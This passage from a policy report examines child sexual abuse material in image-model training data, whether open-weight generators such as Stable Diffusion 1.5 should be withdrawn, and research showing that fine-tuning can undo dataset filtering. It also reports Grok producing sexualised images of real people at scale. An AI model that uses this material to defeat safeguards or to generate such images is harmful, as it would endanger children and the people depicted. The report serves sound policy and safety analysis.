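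The bill has had no further action since the day it was introduced, when the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*. A tracker of selected federal AI bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one as enacted by 16 June 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which covers the publication of intimate images without consent and does not regulate training data.

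## Does the finding show that image models should not be openly released?

Better screening of future datasets does not change the image models that people have already downloaded. Critics have used the Stanford finding to make two arguments against those models. Some argue that a model that learned from abuse images is unfit for use and that platforms should withdraw it. Others argue that nobody can supervise or recall an open-weight model, whatever it learned from. People often make both arguments together, but the remedies differ. A developer can meet the first objection by training a new model on clean data, but would have no more control over that model than over the old one once people had downloaded it.

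### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

In his report, Thiel asked platforms to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. He told O'Brien and Hadero that this applied particularly to versions often used to make abusive images. His criteria were therefore more about use and safeguards than training data. He singled out Civitai, a model-sharing site popular with people who make AI pornography. Lloyd Richardson, C3P's director of information technology, said that withdrawing the model could achieve little. "We can't take that back," he said, because many people already had it on their own computers.

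IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) makes the clearest argument from taint, which is that using the model revictimises the children in its training data even when the output is harmless. The article, by AI safety experts who had been pressing companies to drop the model, also points to misuse, citing an IWF study of one dark-web forum. Of more than 11,000 AI-generated images posted there in a month, IWF judged nearly 3,000 criminal.

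The article called on platforms to remove any model known to have been trained on CSAM or capable of producing it. The second condition is much broader, since it could cover most open image models that can depict both children and nudity, even if their training data contained no CSAM. The article also overstated the problem when it said that every model trained on LAION-5B had learned from CSAM, since developers often used only a subset of the dataset.

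Stable Diffusion 1.5 was then the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with over six million downloads in a month. Runway, which had released it, removed it on 29 August 2024. ABC News reported that David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway days earlier why it was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code" that it no longer actively maintained. The timing suggests that outside pressure played a part, but Runway did not say so.

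The other companies mostly disclaimed responsibility. Stability AI told IEEE Spectrum that it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5, although it had paid for the computing power to train it, and that its later models had robust safeguards. Hugging Face did not directly say why it hosted the model. It said that it did not tolerate CSAM and encouraged people to use a safer variant. After the model was removed, it added that the removal had not been its decision. Civitai kept the model and hundreds of derivatives. Its spokesperson said the company did not know what data the model had trained on and would remove it only on evidence of misuse. This was a weak answer eight months after the Stanford report, which had covered both the data and the misuse.

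### Did the abuse images change what the model can do?

Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, called Stable Diffusion 1.5 a "uniquely high risk" in a 2024 case study for Partnership on AI, partly because of the CSAM in its training data and partly because the data combined explicit images of adults with ordinary images of children. But Thorn also reported that the most popular tools in dark-web abuse communities were versions of the model that people had trained further on adult pornography. Some offenders had added CSAM as well. If offenders improve the model this way, the few illegal images in its original training data probably matter less than the freedom to alter it.

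The direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their data contain abuse images, and then compare what they can produce. Researchers can't do this legally or ethically. In December 2025, Cretu and colleagues instead asked whether a developer could prevent a model from producing CSAM by removing every image of a child from the training data. This goes much further than removing known CSAM, and Thorn recommends it for datasets that include adult sexual content.

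They first defined what it would mean for a model to be secure. If each attempt to produce a forbidden image succeeds with probability *r*, then at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. For example, if one attempt in ten works, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of success. An offender's total time is the time spent altering the model plus the time spent on those attempts. A developer wants that total to be impractically long, such as 20 years.

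Under this definition, hosted and open-weight models need different defences. Users usually can't alter a hosted model, so its developer has to make misuse take a very large number of attempts. Because anyone can alter an open-weight model, its developer has to make altering it about as hard as training a new model from scratch, and existing models are far from meeting that standard.

Cretu and colleagues then tested more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children from images, captions or both. The best found about 94% of the images that showed a child, but also wrongly flagged 35% of those that did not. If 7% of the 2.32 billion English entries in LAION-5B show a child, as in one of the test datasets, missing 6% of them would leave roughly ten million images of children. Checking a dataset of that size one image at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method.

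To test such a filter, the researchers trained models with the architecture of the first Stable Diffusion versions on two public datasets, once with all the images and once without those in which the filter had detected a child. They could not test for CSAM, so they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. Human raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses and how old the child looked.

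The filtered models still produced images of a child wearing glasses with high probability within 12 attempts, though the children looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models. After further training on ordinary images of children, the filtered models needed about as many attempts as the unfiltered ones, and the age gap shrank to two years. Further training could restore the ability to generate such images even when the original filtering had been perfect. Cretu and colleagues concluded that filtering out children gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones.

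Filtering also had side effects. One model had trouble drawing playgrounds, and both filtered models made mothers look older. An earlier research group removed all people from its training data and could no longer get its model to draw anyone, but few users would want such a model.

The stand-in limits what the experiment can show about CSAM. It covers only images with visible faces, and any bodies in them are clothed. It doesn't test poses or images without faces, both of which may matter to offenders. Cretu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's abilities may differ between the stand-in and CSAM, and that they can't check. The models were also trained on a far smaller scale than Stable Diffusion, although the researchers expect larger datasets to make misuse easier because more images of children would get past the filter. They also tested only filtering, whereas a company that hosts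 a model can block requests and check outputs as well.

Even with these limits, the results weaken the argument from taint as a claim about what models can do. If a model can relearn to depict children after training on data with none, removing a few thousand abuse images is unlikely to make it safe. The experiment does not show that the abuse images had no effect, because it did not compare models trained with and without them. The moral objection also remains, since using a product made from abuse images may wrong the victims whatever the product can do. But this objection applies equally to a hosted model trained on the same images, so it is a reason to retrain or retire particular models rather than to oppose open release.

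The argument from control is stronger, because if people can undo even perfect filtering, a developer who cleans the data and then releases the weights has not prevented misuse.

### Can careful developers still reduce the harm?

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that they can. Their co-author Stella Biderman is from EleutherAI, a research group that itself releases open models, so the argument does not come from opponents of openness. The paper is mainly about fake sexual videos of real people, but its lessons come from the image generators of 2022.

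OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April of that year as a hosted model. It filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit requests, checked the outputs and suspended suspicious users. Stable Diffusion followed in August with open weights. Its training data included pornography, and users could switch off its safety filter. Researchers later got some explicit images out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people. Versions of Stable Diffusion became leading tools for that purpose.

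This comparison can't separate the effect of openness from the effect of the data, because the two models differed in both. Comparing versions of Stable Diffusion is more useful, because versions 1 and 2 were both released with open weights. Stability AI trained version 2 on part of LAION-5B after removing adult content with LAION's filter. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 sexually explicit models derived from version 1, 186 from version 2, and 19,015 from a later version, SDXL. The researchers infer that Stability AI had gone back to training on sexual content, though the company's technical report on SDXL gave no details.

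Much of the drop in explicit models, from 37,075 derived from version 1 to 186 derived from version 2, reflects how few people built anything on version 2. Version 1 had 0.49 explicit derivatives for every ordinary one, and version 2 had 0.20, which implies that ordinary derivatives also became about 80 times rarer. The explicit share of all derivatives therefore fell by about half, from 33% to 17%, while the number of explicit models fell by a factor of 200. Filtering may have made version 2 less popular, since users complained on forums that people had abandoned it because it could not make explicit images. But those users could go back to version 1, which nobody could take away from them. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may also have contributed.

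Kamachee and colleagues cite Cretu and colleagues and agree that enough further training can always restore a filtered ability. The two groups disagree about whether the extra effort is worth imposing. Cretu and colleagues warn that small barriers may not stop determined offenders, who already break the law, share costs and may not mind waiting days for a result. Kamachee and colleagues look at the total amount of abuse, and note that many of those who make fake nudes are teenagers with little skill. They compare this to piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, although determined users could still find the files.

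The papers also study different filters. Stability AI removed sexual content, while Cretu and colleagues removed images of children. They chose children because sexually explicit conduct is harder to define, and they note that other researchers still got explicit images from Stable Diffusion 2.

Both positions could be right about different offenders. But an extra hurdle doesn't deter a teenager who can download an open model that a skilled person has already altered. The benefit of filtering therefore depends heavily on whether sites remove altered models, and their record is mixed. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from regulators and payment processors, which 404 Media called a major blow to the trade. Users then saved over 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite requests to remove them.

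Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn proposed in 2023 that platforms fingerprint abusive models, as they already do with abusive images. Fingerprinting would help against exact copies, but to catch altered versions, platforms would need something like a perceptual hash for models.

A more direct remedy is to make the model hard to retrain. Kamachee and colleagues describe an experimental method that resisted 2,500 steps of further training on explicit material while still letting the model learn from harmless images. This is progress on the weakness that Cretu and colleagues identified, though it is far from making alteration as hard as training from scratch. Developers seem to make little use of such methods, as none of the ten makers of popular open video models in the survey reported using any.

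### The defence from marginal risk

Defenders of open models reply that critics should count only the harm that openness adds, known as marginal risk. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, adopted this approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It took its definition from a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, which defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase intentional misuse "beyond closed foundation models or pre-existing technologies".

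The agency received 332 comments. It cited Hugging Face's submission among those that described innovation and research as the main benefits of openness. Stability AI argued in its submission that open models lower costs for small businesses. The company has also made a safety argument, saying in *Stable Safety* that open models let researchers and authorities "look under the hood".

NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, and its fact sheet (NTIA, 2024) advised against restricting the systems then available. Public Knowledge, a group that supports open models, welcomed this as confirmation that many arguments for restriction lacked concrete evidence.

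CSAM was an exception. NTIA's chapter *Societal Risks and Well-Being* found that open models did increase the marginal risk of CSAM and of nonconsensual sexual images, compared with both hosted models and older technology. Before these models, synthetic CSAM was mostly unrealistic, such as anime drawings, and a convincing fake took considerable skill and time. Open models made realistic images quick and easy to produce, in numbers that could overwhelm platforms and the police. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) likewise describes the arrival of open-source image generators as a "significant step-change" in misuse.

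The agency found this but did not recommend restrictions because its mandate covered larger models. In his executive order, President Biden had asked about models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million, and no open image generator of the time had more than 10 billion. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* pointed out that a restriction based on size would therefore miss the models that people use to make CSAM. The report's overall advice is weak support for releasing image generators because it was mainly about much larger models, most of which produce text.

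Marginal risk is also difficult to apply once models are public. NTIA counts only the risk that a new release adds to earlier open releases. Because Stable Diffusion 1.5 is still in circulation, a new open model of similar ability adds little risk by this measure, even if its developer took no precautions. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another. It also noted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a model's release, when the restriction could no longer work. This happened with Stable Diffusion, whose misuse Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff described in June 2023, about ten months after the first version came out.

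### Hosted models after Grok

The marginal risk of openness depends on how safe hosted models are, and one hosted model failed badly in the winter of 2025–26. Users of Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's platform X, used its image-editing feature to sexualise photographs of real people. Kamachee and colleagues cite figures of up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour at the peak. That number includes images of adults, and it is unclear how many met the legal definition of CSAM. Weeks earlier, the same researchers had measured how often Reddit users discussed Grok in connection with explicit videos and found the share lower than for the most misused open models.

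Stanford CIS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* reports that Musk had to restrict the feature after an international outcry, and that some countries banned the chatbot. Lawfare judged that Musk had not really fixed the problem, and contrasted this with Google, which switched off image generation in Gemini after it produced historically absurd pictures of Nazis.

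Grok weakens the assumption that hosted models are safe. If the alternative to an open model is a hosted one whose owner permits sexual images, openness adds less risk than a comparison with DALL-E 2 suggests. But the owner of a hosted model can change it for everyone at once, and a government can pressure the owner. Neither was possible with Stable Diffusion 1.5, even after its publisher withdrew it.

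Open models also leave investigators with less information. Stability AI says in its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* that it attaches signed records of origin to images from its hosted service, but not to those from its openly released models. Responding to a criminal case involving Stable Diffusion, the company told NBC News that its licences prohibit abuse. In the same NBC News report, which Stanford CIS reproduced, the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn said that open-source tools had made the authorities' work harder.

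The recent figures do not show whether open or hosted models are responsible for more abuse. Kamachee and colleagues report that the IWF found 26,362% more photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 than in 2024. That is about 265 times as many, which implies a very small number in 2024, and the percentage does not separate open models from hosted ones. NTIA wrote in 2024 that open models produced most such material, and the figures for Grok do not refute that for CSAM.

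American law mostly targets the images and the people who make them. Pfefferkorn told Tech Policy Press that for three decades, federal law has prohibited people from using computers to turn pictures of identifiable children into CSAM. An Arkansas law from April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator that people used to make sexual deepfakes, if it lacked "reasonable safeguards". The test applies to both open and hosted models, whether or not their training data contained CSAM. A court applying it to an open model would have to decide whether a safeguard that users can remove is reasonable.
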